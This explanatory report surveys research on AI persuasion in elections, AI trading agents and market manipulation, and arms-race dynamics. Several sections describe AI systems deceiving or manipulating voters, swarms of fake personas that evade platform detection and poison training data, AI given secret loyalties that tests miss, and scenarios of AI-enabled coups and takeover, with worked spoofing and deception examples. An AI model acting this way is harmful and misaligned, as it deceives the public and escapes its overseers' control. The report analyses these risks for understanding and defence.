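# Strong AI in Election Campaigns and Market Manipulation, and the Arms Race Between States

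## What strong AI, manipulation and an arms race mean here

Advanced artificial intelligence can write to voters individually, argue with them in conversation, produce recordings of events that never happened, and place orders on a stock exchange. Campaigns, governments, companies and traders could use it to change how people vote or to move share prices, and a state that sees a rival doing so may decide to do the same. Political scientists, computer scientists, financial economists and international relations scholars each study part of this, but they use some of the same terms differently. "Manipulation" means one thing in a persuasion experiment and another on a stock exchange, and writers use "arms race" for several different contests.

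### Strong AI

In this report, "strong AI" means AI that does the work of a campaign or a trading desk at least as well as skilled people, whether or not it understands what it is doing. In philosophy, the term is John Searle's name for the claim that a suitably programmed computer has a mind.

Most of the systems discussed here run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge quantities of text to write and converse. An assistant is a general-purpose chatbot for the public, such as ChatGPT. An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Exame's *O que os agentes de IA revelam sobre o futuro do trabalho* (2026) gives an office example in which a chatbot can suggest the wording of a payment reminder, while an agent looks up the overdue invoices, writes the reminders and logs them. An AI swarm is many agents that run separate personas and coordinate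 towards one goal. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) add in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the personas keep their identities and memories over time, vary their tone, adapt to the replies they get and work across several platforms.

Current AI systems already outperform skilled people at one part of campaigning. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive in text conversation than champion debaters and professional canvassers, though its lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. The researchers also supplied the audience, whereas a real campaign has to find people and get them to reply.

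Strong AI looks further off in trading. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) replayed three stretches of the US stock market (the 2020 crash and rebound, the 2022 decline and the 2026 rally) and showed each agent a headline only after the minute it was published. None of the 91 runs, across six models, earned a statistically significant alpha, meaning a return beyond what the market and common investing styles would have earned. The stocks the agents chose did no better than random stocks from the same sector. But the agents followed instructions reliably. A single rule about holding cash cut the share of one agent's portfolio held in stocks by about 30 percentage points. This matters for manipulation because a manipulator already has a strategy and needs the agent only to carry it out. Wang tested small and mid-size models, so the results may not hold for the strongest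 ones.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result, a 34.5% return on a simulated-money account between March and August 2026, against 14.4% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language model, and it fell further from its peak than the fund did.

Broader tests of professional work also show mixed results. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that the best model in November finished 41.3% of 240 real freelance jobs to a professional standard, up from 2.5% a year earlier, on a test that leaves out client contact and projects lasting months. On a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers fields such as chip design, law and finance, the leading model completed 12% of tasks and only one model scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi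 Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026).

### One campaign message, four ways

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener is free to weigh. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's judgement, for instance by exploiting a bias. Deception, which means deliberately planting a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Campaigns also rely on mobilisation, which means getting people who already agree to act.

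Suppose a county closed a town's clinic in March, the nearest other clinic is forty minutes away, and a candidate named Lee promises to reopen the town's clinic.

| Method | Message |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | "Our nearest clinic is now forty minutes away. Lee's budget sets aside the money to reopen ours, and the figures are on her website." |
| Manipulation without a lie | "Picture your mother on the kitchen floor, and the nearest doctor forty minutes away. Could you forgive yourself for voting against Lee?" |
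| Deception | "Lee's opponent has signed a secret deal to sell the clinic building the day after the election." (He has signed nothing.) |
| Mobilisation | "You told us you support Lee. Your polling station is the library on Mill Lane, open from seven until ten on Thursday. What time will you go?" |

The guilt-laden message contains no false statement. The deceptive message gives the voter a false premise but leaves their reasoning intact. The reminder doesn't change anyone's opinion of Lee, but the same text with the wrong date would be deception aimed at keeping people from voting.

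Theorists disagree about where manipulation begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. By that definition, a voter who understands exactly how the guilt-laden message is meant to influence her, and gives in anyway, may not count as manipulated, though she probably does under the test used by Akbulut and colleagues. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that defining manipulation as bypassing reason also misses cases, since peer pressure and charm can manipulate people whose reasoning still works. "Manipulation" here covers both deceiving people and getting round their judgement, and some messages will be borderline.

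Akbulut and colleagues also separate the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. A manipulative message wrongs its target even if it fails, but how much power it gives the sender depends on whether it works. Researchers usually report how well a message works as a percentage-point (pp) effect, the gap between people who got the message and a control group who did not. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the control group chatted about something neutral. If the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 pp. Everyone may have moved a little without crossing the middle, so this does not mean that eight people in a hundred changed sides. For behaviour, the effect is the gap in the share who act. If 62% of one group vote and 60% of the other, the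 effect is 2 pp.

The total effect also depends on reach, the number of people who see the message or hold the conversation, multiplied by the effect on each person. In an electorate of a million, a chatbot that raises turnout by 3 percentage points among the one voter in fifty who talks to it adds 600 votes.

### Two ways to manipulate a market

Market manipulation means creating a false or misleading picture of supply, demand or price. Manipulators can do this through trading, including placing orders that are never executed, or through the information they spread.

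Most electronic exchanges keep an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a taker. Such an exchange processes each order as it arrives, giving priority by price and then by time (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). Suppose the highest bid for a share is $10.00. A trader with 1,000 shares to sell offers them at $10.05, then places orders to buy 20,000 shares at $9.99, just below the best bid, where they are unlikely to trade. Other traders see heavy demand, expect the price to rise and buy her shares at $10.05. She then cancels her buy orders, having made $50 more than she would have by selling to the highest bidder.

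*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes spoofing as placing "orders not intended for transaction". Spoofing is hard to prove because it depends on intent, and honest traders cancel orders too. Wash trading is a related practice in which someone trades with himself to fake activity.

Suppose the trader manipulates by information, placing only genuine orders. She buys 1,000 shares at $10.00, then circulates a forged announcement that a larger company will buy the firm at $13.00. She might attach a deepfake, a realistic image, recording or video that AI has made or altered to depict something that did not happen. The price jumps to $11.00 and she sells for a $1,000 profit. The firm denies the story, the price falls back, and whoever bought at $11.00 bears the loss.

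Trading agents may blur the line between the two methods. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes how one unverified post could lead many similar agents to buy or sell at once. In a thin order book, one with few offers waiting, their genuine orders would move the price without any spoofing by the attacker. Tacit collusion is a separate problem in which competitors keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement. It can distort prices even when nobody has faked an order or a report.

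### Who would use it, and for what

Campaigns try to persuade undecided voters and get their supporters to the polls. They already send billions of text messages each election cycle, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. Holding a real conversation with each recipient used to take a volunteer's time. The same researchers warn that whoever has the most capable AI could beat rivals with better arguments or more talented advocates.

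A government wants to stay in office, and it has advantages a challenger lacks, such as public records on its citizens and the power to write the rules on both AI and elections. Schroeder and colleagues note that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and may not want to restrict a tool that helps them.

Foreign states may want a friendlier government in the target country, a more divided rival, or a public that no longer trusts its institutions. They usually pursue these goals through influence operations, which are organised attempts to shift opinion or behaviour, in most cases by an organiser that hides its identity. Votes are a poor measure of whether these operations succeed. Schroeder and colleagues observe that some operators may even welcome exposure, because proof of manipulation itself causes confusion. A state could also try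 to damage a rival's markets, even if it made no profit.

AI companies want revenue and lenient regulation, and their owners have political preferences. Companies that run chatbots already have an audience. Hundreds of millions of people consult chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and each company decides how its chatbot answers.

A manipulator wants profit and does not care whether a price is right, as long as she closes her position in time. Some traders already let AI agents trade for them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports on 3,505 user-funded accounts, each with an AI agent that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days early that year. A manipulator could use such agents or target them.

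These roles overlap. Every government in office is also a foreign state to its neighbours, and a company that sells AI to campaigns may have interests that depend on decisions by the government its clients hope to form.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the standard account of why states that want only safety end up arming against each other. The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to protect itself will "decrease the security of others". Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size menaced any country with a coast or colonies. Other states may then arm too, Jervis writes, "because they fear attack from the first state". States are in an arms race when each side builds up a capability because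 the other is building it. Matching is a narrower term for building an offensive capability because a rival has it.

Jervis reprints a British memorandum of 1903 that shows how a participant in such a rivalry reasoned. In it, W. G. Nicholson weighed building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if only Britain built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson favoured building but, as Jervis remarks, left out the possibility that neither side would build.

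Arms races can also occur between private firms. Aldridge describes trading firms that buy ever faster connections to exchanges because slow firms lose money to faster ones. All of them pay for the speed, and competition erases the gains. Military build-ups do not always come from fear, either. Jervis also warns against mistaking an aggressor for a state with limited grievances, and cites Britain's treatment of Hitler as an example.

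Influence fits Jervis's account because he includes meddling in other countries' politics among the things states do for safety. A government that fears hostile ideas next door may interfere there first, to create what he calls an "ideological buffer zone". The tools are also hard to sort into defensive and offensive, since an AI swarm built to test a country's own defences could also be used against another country.

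### Two races

Much writing on AI and "the arms race" concerns the race to build the most capable AI. The main competitors are the companies that train the largest models and the states that want those companies on their side, and success depends on money, chips and research talent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) is typical of the evidence about this race. It reports OpenAI's own estimate that its agents finished 46% of such tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

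The race to use AI for influence is easier to enter, because a small state or a single party can rent or download a model. Schroeder and colleagues point out that openly released models lower the barrier further. Progress in this race would show in votes, opinions and prices, which tests of research skill don't measure.

The first race supplies tools for the second, but a country can lead in one without leading in the other. According to Akbulut and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Hackenburg's group found that factual richness increased an AI's persuasiveness more than model size did. If that holds, a country with the second-best models could have influence tools about as good as the leader's. Schroeder and colleagues also use "arms race" for the contest between platforms that detect fake accounts and operators who disguise them. In that contest an attacker faces a defender, and neither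 has to copy the other.

### From a capability to a race

The fear of an arms race in influence assumes that AI can move people or prices enough to matter, that someone will use it to do so, and that rivals will notice and match them.

Suppose one state runs a swarm of false personas during a neighbour's election, the neighbour's intelligence service finds the accounts, and its government pays for a swarm of its own. This escalation would not have happened if the personas changed almost no votes and both governments knew it, if the first state had preferred a cheaper method, or if the swarm had stayed hidden. The neighbour could also have removed the accounts and warned its voters without building a swarm in return.

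Experiments and simulations provide evidence on the first link, while evidence on the others comes from recorded cases and from what governments decide and fund. The links also depend on one another more than the word "chain" suggests. An intelligence service can count fake accounts far more easily than changed votes, so a government may have to decide whether to match a rival's weapon before it knows whether the weapon works. Jervis observes that leaders act on "the vulnerability they feel", which may differ from their actual vulnerability. He also holds that a state able to absorb a rival's first success need not match its arms in peacetime. Americans argued over this before the United States built the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe.

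## The view that advanced AI will let its owners steer votes and prices

Some writers on AI expect whoever controls the best systems to gain more power over elections and markets than any party or trading firm has ever had. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in Mind Matters' *How AI could run the world* (2018), argued in a review of Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* that once an algorithm knows people better than they know themselves, democratic elections and free markets become obsolete and authority passes to algorithms. Both institutions rely on people making their own choices, so anyone who can predict and steer those choices could control either.

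In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI persuades at least as well as the most skilled people.
2. An extra conversation costs almost nothing, so one owner can hold millions at once and fit each to the listener.
3. A few companies or governments control the best systems, or decide who may use them.
4. Detection, law and public wariness improve more slowly than the systems do.
5. So whoever controls the best systems gains power over opinion and, through opinion, over elections.

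The conclusion also requires people to take part in these conversations and to act on them afterwards, which the list takes for granted.

The claim that AI persuasion is cheap is in tension with the claim that only a few people control it. For example, a chatbot might gain one party 600 votes in an electorate of a million. If the rival party rents the same chatbot and reaches as many of its own supporters, it also gains 600 votes and the margin does not change. If the rival can get only a chatbot one third as effective, it gains 200 votes and the margin moves 400 votes against it. The advantage therefore comes from the difference between the two systems.

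In *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark quotes Hackenburg's group as saying that persuasive AI could consolidate influence among people who are already powerful. If it became cheap and widely available, it could instead help small charities, activists and people who represent themselves in court compete with richer opponents. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks societies will have to choose who gets the capability. He warns that confining it to governments could help authoritarian regimes stay in power.

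### The same argument for markets

For markets, the premises are that AI trades better than professionals, that one owner can run it across thousands of securities at once, that rivals lack it, and that exchanges and regulators are slow to notice. Such an owner could profit without manipulation, by judging prices better than everyone else. The owner could also mislead other traders, for example by buying a company's shares and then having a swarm of fake investors spread a rumour about it.

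An advantage in trading is harder to turn into power than an advantage in campaigning. A party that wins narrowly holds the whole office for years, whereas a trader has to find someone to take the other side of every trade, and her own buying pushes the price against her. If a rumour lifts a share by a dollar, she needs a million shares to make a million dollars, and buying that many could raise the price before she spreads the rumour. Researchers also have not shown that AI trades better than professionals, and the agents that Wang tested earned no significant alpha.

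### A company with a secret AI

The fictional prologue to *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark, describes in detail how AI could give its owners political control. Nautilus reprinted it as *The Last Invention of Man*. In the story, a group inside a technology company, the Omega Team, secretly builds an AI called Prometheus that is good at one thing, programming AI systems. Within a day, Prometheus has redesigned itself many times.

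The Omegas first use their AI to earn money on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, under the names of thousands of invented workers. Every dollar they spend on computing brings in more than two, and customers pay after about eight hours, so the Omegas can double their money every eight hours, or multiply it by eight each day. They cap their earnings at about a million dollars a day to avoid attracting attention.

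They then consider the stock market but decide against it, because new rules on derivatives limit what they can do there and because, although they expect to beat other investors, they expect to earn far more by selling their own products. They choose to make animated series, and three months later their media company takes in over $100 million a day.

The Omegas move into politics later and more slowly. Within a year they open free news channels without advertisements. In a divided country they run one for each faction, under apparently separate owners, and earn that faction's trust before they try to change anyone's mind. Serious persuasion begins about two years after the launch of Prometheus, with sympathetic stories about old enemies and documentaries about nuclear winter. Their free online courses include "persuasion sequences", in which each video shifts the viewer's opinion a little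 and makes the next one more appealing. Parties that adopt the Omegas' programme of tax cuts, free trade and open borders win by landslides with candidates Prometheus has picked. Eventually an alliance of Omega companies takes over most of the work of national governments.

The Omegas win these elections partly through persuasion and partly because their companies pay for jobs, schools and health care. Tegmark observes that the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of the world's income, so the Omegas could win their votes by sharing a modest part of their profits. Many of these voters reward a real improvement in their lives, but the Omegas deceive them about who is behind the parties and the news. The story therefore can't show how successful the Omegas would have been with better arguments alone.

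The plot also requires that no other company or state has a comparable AI for several years, and that no journalist or tax authority traces the shell companies. If two such teams backed opposing parties, the landslides would be much less likely. Late in the story, investment firms find that their trading algorithms do worse than simple index funds because someone keeps outsmarting them. Tegmark attributes this to superior trading and describes no false orders or reports.

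Mind Matters objects that Tegmark never explains why Prometheus would want anything. The objection matters less for this part of his story, because the human owners set its goals and keep it off the internet in case it develops goals of its own.

### Persuasion tools without a superhuman AI

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) reaches a milder version of the conclusion without assuming a secret project or a superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists tools that already existed in weak form, including software that analyses which messages work, feeds that choose what people read, and chatbots. He also describes a "coach" that would study a target and tell a human persuader what to say next. He expects such tools to improve because an AI system can learn from millions of conversations and quickly identify what worked, whereas a human persuader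 can never practise on millions of similar people.

In his account, people use the tools on themselves and their fellow believers as well as on outsiders. A movement with more money and data gets better tools, keeps more of its members and collects more data from them. If the tools are unevenly distributed, he expects fewer and stronger ideologies to remain, even if no single owner has a monopoly.

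The tools need not be powerful either. He gave the example of software that makes a movement's messages spread at a 10% higher rate. If that advantage held at every round of sharing, a message would reach about 2.6 times as many new readers in the tenth round as it otherwise would. He still expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too, with "an overall shift in the balance that isn't huge".

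In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. In the story's 2024, Russia and other states use language models to produce far more propaganda. Before an election that Kamala Harris wins, political campaigns train models on polling data, rewarding them for content that moves the average reader towards a chosen opinion. Companies train chatbots partly on whether they convince users to hold "better views".

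In the story, regulation is patchy and poorly enforced by 2026, and the internet has split into four territories, under the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Control becomes concentrated because models for propaganda and censorship are expensive to train, so small organisations rent a large company's models and accept its slant. A Christian coalition that builds its own social network, email and news service ends up years behind.

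### How the forecasts have held up

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast did well on technology but badly on propaganda. He reviewed it with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and they agreed that AI assistants had arrived roughly on schedule. The contest between the United States and China over chips had also come, though in 2022 instead of 2024. He had wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease. He said "I basically missed this" about the predicted surge in AI propaganda, since some had appeared, but less than he had feared. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which otherwise praises the forecast, also lists the predicted rise in AI propaganda among its errors.

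Kokotajlo used to explain the failed prediction by saying that governments, companies and campaigns had been slow to adopt the tools, but he told Collier he was no longer sure. He also suggested that technology companies now take sides less openly than they did in 2021. Collier added that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers on many disputed questions, and that developers seem to find it hard to train models to nudge users politically in subtle ways. Kokotajlo also pointed to a technical obstacle, which is that a company training a chatbot to change people's opinions has to measure whether they have changed. Hackenburg's experimenters could ask participants to rate their opinions before and after a conversation, but a company that did this to its users would attract notice.

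He thinks the effect could have been as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results, but that it could just as easily have been negligible. Hidden influence is hard to disprove, but a division of the internet into separate political territories would have been easy to see, and it did not happen. Many left-wing users stayed on Twitter even after Elon Musk bought it and changed its politics.

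The 2020 post was more accurate about the tools. Kokotajlo guessed that chatbots too weak to persuade anyone might still make good coaches. Clark reports that Hackenburg's group gave debaters a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them, and that the tool narrowed the AI's lead but did not eliminate it.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that depends much less on persuading voters. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs officials to falsify the count and soldiers to control the streets, and if enough of them refuse, they can stop him. AI that does the work of officials and soldiers would remove that check.

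The three describe several ways this could happen. The head of a government, army or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone involved in building a system could give it a secret loyalty that tests fail to reveal. Or a small group could have exclusive use of AI that is exceptionally good at weapons design, planning, cyberattacks and persuasion.

Persuasion is only one of several AI capabilities the argument relies on, so the argument could hold even if voters proved very hard to sway. An elected leader could weaken the courts, the press and the electoral authorities from within so that votes no longer matter. The argument does require control of AI to be highly concentrated, which is why the three recommend giving several independent bodies access to the same capabilities. It also requires AI that can replace much of a state's workforce, which is still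 a forecast and a much bolder one than the claim that AI can win an argument.

### Swarms and manufactured agreement

Schroeder and colleagues describe a threat that could come from many actors, including some who don't own the best model. They start from a weak precedent, the Russian Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't call the operation a complete failure, because it also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. But human staff are expensive and can write and test only so much, and AI could remove these limits.

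Their argument begins with persistent personas. An account that keeps a record of its conversations could post about football or gardening for months before it mentioned an election. The operator uses software that maps who is connected to whom, finds receptive communities and places personas inside them, each using the group's slang. Platforms usually detect coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent, so accounts that vary their wording and timing can escape detection.

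The next step is manufactured consensus. Personas in separate communities voice the same opinion and like each other's posts, so that groups which normally disagree seem to have reached the same view. Schroeder and colleagues hold that people are swayed more by what their peers appear to think than by evidence. Manufactured consensus also makes a group worse at correcting its members' mistakes. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a rumour correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if they all take their opinion from one source, they are right only as often as that source is.

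Finally, the swarm adapts by testing many versions of a message and spreading the ones that work, potentially through millions of small experiments. It could also infer from replies how people intend to vote, then encourage one side to vote and discourage the other.

Schroeder and colleagues also consider consequences beyond a single vote. Swarms could cast so much doubt on electoral commissions and courts that the public would accept postponing an election. Operators could also fill the web with false stories so that future language models learn them. Schroeder and colleagues suspect the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network of doing this. The network repeats articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit.

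A defender could reply with a swarm of its own, but proponents of this view doubt the contest would be even. Honest defenders can't impersonate people or exploit their biases, and platforms tend to reward outrage over careful argument.

They say the harms depend largely on whether platforms keep rewarding coordinated engagement. A platform that loses users to floods of false accounts has a commercial reason to act. Their case also rests mostly on what AI can do, with little evidence of actual use. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study centred on Mali and Ethiopia, reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams first, in which people supply local knowledge and credibility while AI supplies volume and translation.

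Limited internet access also restricts such operations. In the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region, an estimated 36% of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. But the people online there include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders whose views reach everyone else by radio and word of mouth.

### Which premises can be checked now

| Premise | Who needs it | Evidence so far |
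|---|---|---|
| AI persuades as well as experts | Tegmark. Kokotajlo needs only modest gains, and Schroeder and colleagues only posts that pass as human. Davidson and colleagues could largely do without it. | Experiments can test it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI did better than experts in text conversation. |
| Extra conversations cost very little | Schroeder and colleagues most of all | Researchers can measure the cost of producing text. Whether anyone replies is a separate question. |
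| A few owners control the best systems | Tegmark and Davidson and colleagues. Uneven access is enough for Kokotajlo. | Who owns the leading models is known. How much better they persuade than freely available ones is less clear. |
| Defences lag behind | All of them, to some degree | Mostly a forecast |
| AI trades better than professionals | Anyone who extends the argument to markets | Wang's agents did not, though he left out the largest models. |

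The claim about defences is the hardest to check, because investigators can count only the operations they find. If they find few, there may be few operations, or most may go undetected. Platforms could release test swarms on simulated networks and measure how many their detectors catch. Schroeder and colleagues recommend such simulations, partly because defenders can't see how an attacker's agents make decisions. However, these tests would only show how well detectors catch swarms designed by defenders.

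## The view that voters and markets are hard to move

People who predict that the owners of AI will control politics assume that voters will see its messages and vote differently because of them. Many political scientists and media researchers doubt this. Campaigns spent heavily on persuasion long before chatbots existed, and researchers who measured the results mostly found very small effects. Sceptics about market manipulation argue that anyone who spots a false price can earn money by trading against it.

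### How little campaigns move votes

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pools 40 field experiments on American campaigns and reports nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters and leaves the others alone, and researchers compare how the two groups vote. The table gives the averages for the existing studies, in percentage points of vote share.

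| Election and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

In the last two months of a general election, a campaign gains roughly one vote for every 800 voters it contacts, or one in 175 on the most optimistic estimate. Contacting every voter in an electorate of a million would gain it about 1,300 votes. Kalla and Broockman call this effect "substantively zero". They find clear effects in primaries and ballot measures, though the confidence interval for primaries includes zero.

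They explain the pattern mainly by party labels. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have already learned most of what they care to remember from the news, and most of them choose by the party label on the ballot. Candidates in a primary share a party and ballot measures carry no label, so messages can have more effect. Early contact can also shift opinion before the other side has spoken, but the shift fades.

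The nine new experiments tested doorstep conversation, the method most likely to work. Canvassers from Working America, an advocacy group, asked each voter which issue mattered most and then explained the candidates' records on it. A campaign would probably ask a chatbot to do much the same. The average effect was again zero, and fatigue can't explain this because most of these voters had no visit from any other canvasser.

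Political advertisements also have little effect on voters. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 Americans, in 59 experiments between March and November. Some participants watched campaign advertisements, and others watched one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 pp, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

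Coppock and colleagues tested whether a small average effect hid large effects on some people, and found that it mostly did not. Attack and promotional advertisements worked about equally well, as did those from candidates and outside groups, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly. According to the paper's later *Errata*, one of four statistical tests did find more variation than chance would produce. Coppock and colleagues also point out that journals could have misled readers by printing only the weeks with statistically significant results. Readers would have seen a few advertisements with big effects, some of which had backfired, and theorists might have tried to explain the differences.

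Showing people one advertisement is a weak test of a long campaign, but *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months. Those advertisements also had minimal effects.

### When small effects might grow

A small effect can still decide a close race, as Coppock himself said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale news release. An effect of 0.7 percentage points across a million voters is 7,000 votes, if everyone sees the advertisement and the effect lasts until election day.

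Campaigns can sometimes identify voters who can be persuaded. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 race to find groups that responded, then sent its canvassers to them. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) estimates that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. That is about 45 times the average of one vote per 800 contacts. The method requires money and expertise, and it found responsive groups in only some elections. AI could make the testing cheaper, though a campaign would still have to find out what voters thought after each conversation.

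AI might also argue better than people do. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that campaigns could develop more persuasive messages than those they studied, and in experiments by Hackenburg's group, AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers. If AI tripled canvassers' average effect in a general election, a campaign would still gain only about one vote for every 260 people it talked to. That estimate assumes AI would only multiply the existing effect, which may be wrong. If voters ignore canvassers because they have heard their arguments before, an AI that answers each voter's particular objection might persuade people no canvasser could. Field experiments with AI in real elections could settle this question, which older studies of canvassers cannot answer.

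Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect also applies only to persuasion. They accept that campaigns can raise turnout, so most of their argument would not apply to a campaign that used AI for that purpose. Their experiments do not measure what would happen if a candidate stopped campaigning or changed position on an issue. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* observes that no candidate will stop advertising to serve as a control group.

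### The demand for false content

Early sceptics about AI-made misinformation focused more on what people choose to read than on how they vote. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that cheaper production would increase consumption only if people wanted more false stories than they could find. Few people do, since false stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very little of them. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions sought them out.

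They also think better fakes would change little, because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the fakes. AI also helps honest journalists, and reliable content is much more common than misinformation. They calculated that AI would therefore have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it improved that of reliable news for misinformation to gain more overall.

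The 2024 elections were the first large test of this view. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every case of AI use in that year's elections recorded by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. In one of these, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. They estimated that producing something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each deceptive case. One supposed deepfake turned out to feature a hired actor.

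Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that misinformation mostly reaches people who already agree with it and don't need a polished fake. The makers of one Indian video, for example, had an opposition leader predicting his opponent's victory just by cutting the word "not" from a real speech. They say their account fits best where a race is close and polarised and the main parties can reach voters equally well, because voters there already have all the misinformation they want.

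Their sample was incomplete. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, confirmed 231 deepfakes around the American presidential election alone, between May and December 2024. The larger count makes the share of harmless cases in the smaller sample less certain, though it does not show that the fakes worked.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives another reason for the restraint of 2024. It reports that influencers and political consultants kept their use of AI obvious or promotional to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If fear of exposure held them back, it would deter an anonymous operator abroad much less than a local consultant, so the restraint of 2024 would be weak evidence of what foreign states might do.

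The demand account is weakest where voters have few other sources of information. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media and did not rule out larger effects elsewhere. In the United States, Jackson and Conroy, writing for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, in 2024, thought local races might be more vulnerable than the presidential race. National reporters quickly expose a fake of a presidential candidate, but many towns have lost the local newspaper that would have exposed a fake of a mayor.

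The argument that misinformation depends on people's demand for it does not apply to AI assistants, because someone who asks a chatbot where a candidate stands can get a false answer while wanting a true one. Kapoor and Narayanan recognised that chatbots often got election questions wrong, but treated these errors as mistakes. Simon, Altay and Mercier saw no clear way for such mistakes to do serious harm when users meant well. Neither group considered a company slanting the answers on purpose.

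The sceptics have since conceded part of their case. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier called the persuasive advantage of AI-personalised content unproven and declined to discuss chatbots that befriend people before misleading them, because they considered the idea too speculative. Two years later Simon and Altay accepted that conversations with AI change opinions on many subjects, but doubted that they do so better than the best existing messages. Later results from Hackenburg's group have weakened that doubt, at least for text conversations. In a later opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon still expects little effect on election results. He points out that participants in a large British persuasion experiment were paid to talk to the AI, and he worries more that careless use of AI by governments and the press will erode trust in them.

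### Reach matters more than skill

The case for scepticism therefore rests increasingly on reach. According to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive per viewer as the average one.

Suppose a typical post reaches 1,000 people and persuades 1% of them, or ten people. A post three times as persuasive would win over 30, while an ordinary post that reached 100,000 people would win over 1,000. AI that improves the wording of posts makes them more persuasive, which in this example matters less than reach.

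More popular videos may also be less persuasive. Campaigns & Elections' *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?* reports that strategists at Harmony Labs tested a series of videos on Facebook and found that the most viewed were not necessarily the most persuasive and were sometimes less so. This weakens the argument but doesn't overturn it, because a video that persuades half as well but reaches a hundred times as many people still has fifty times the effect.

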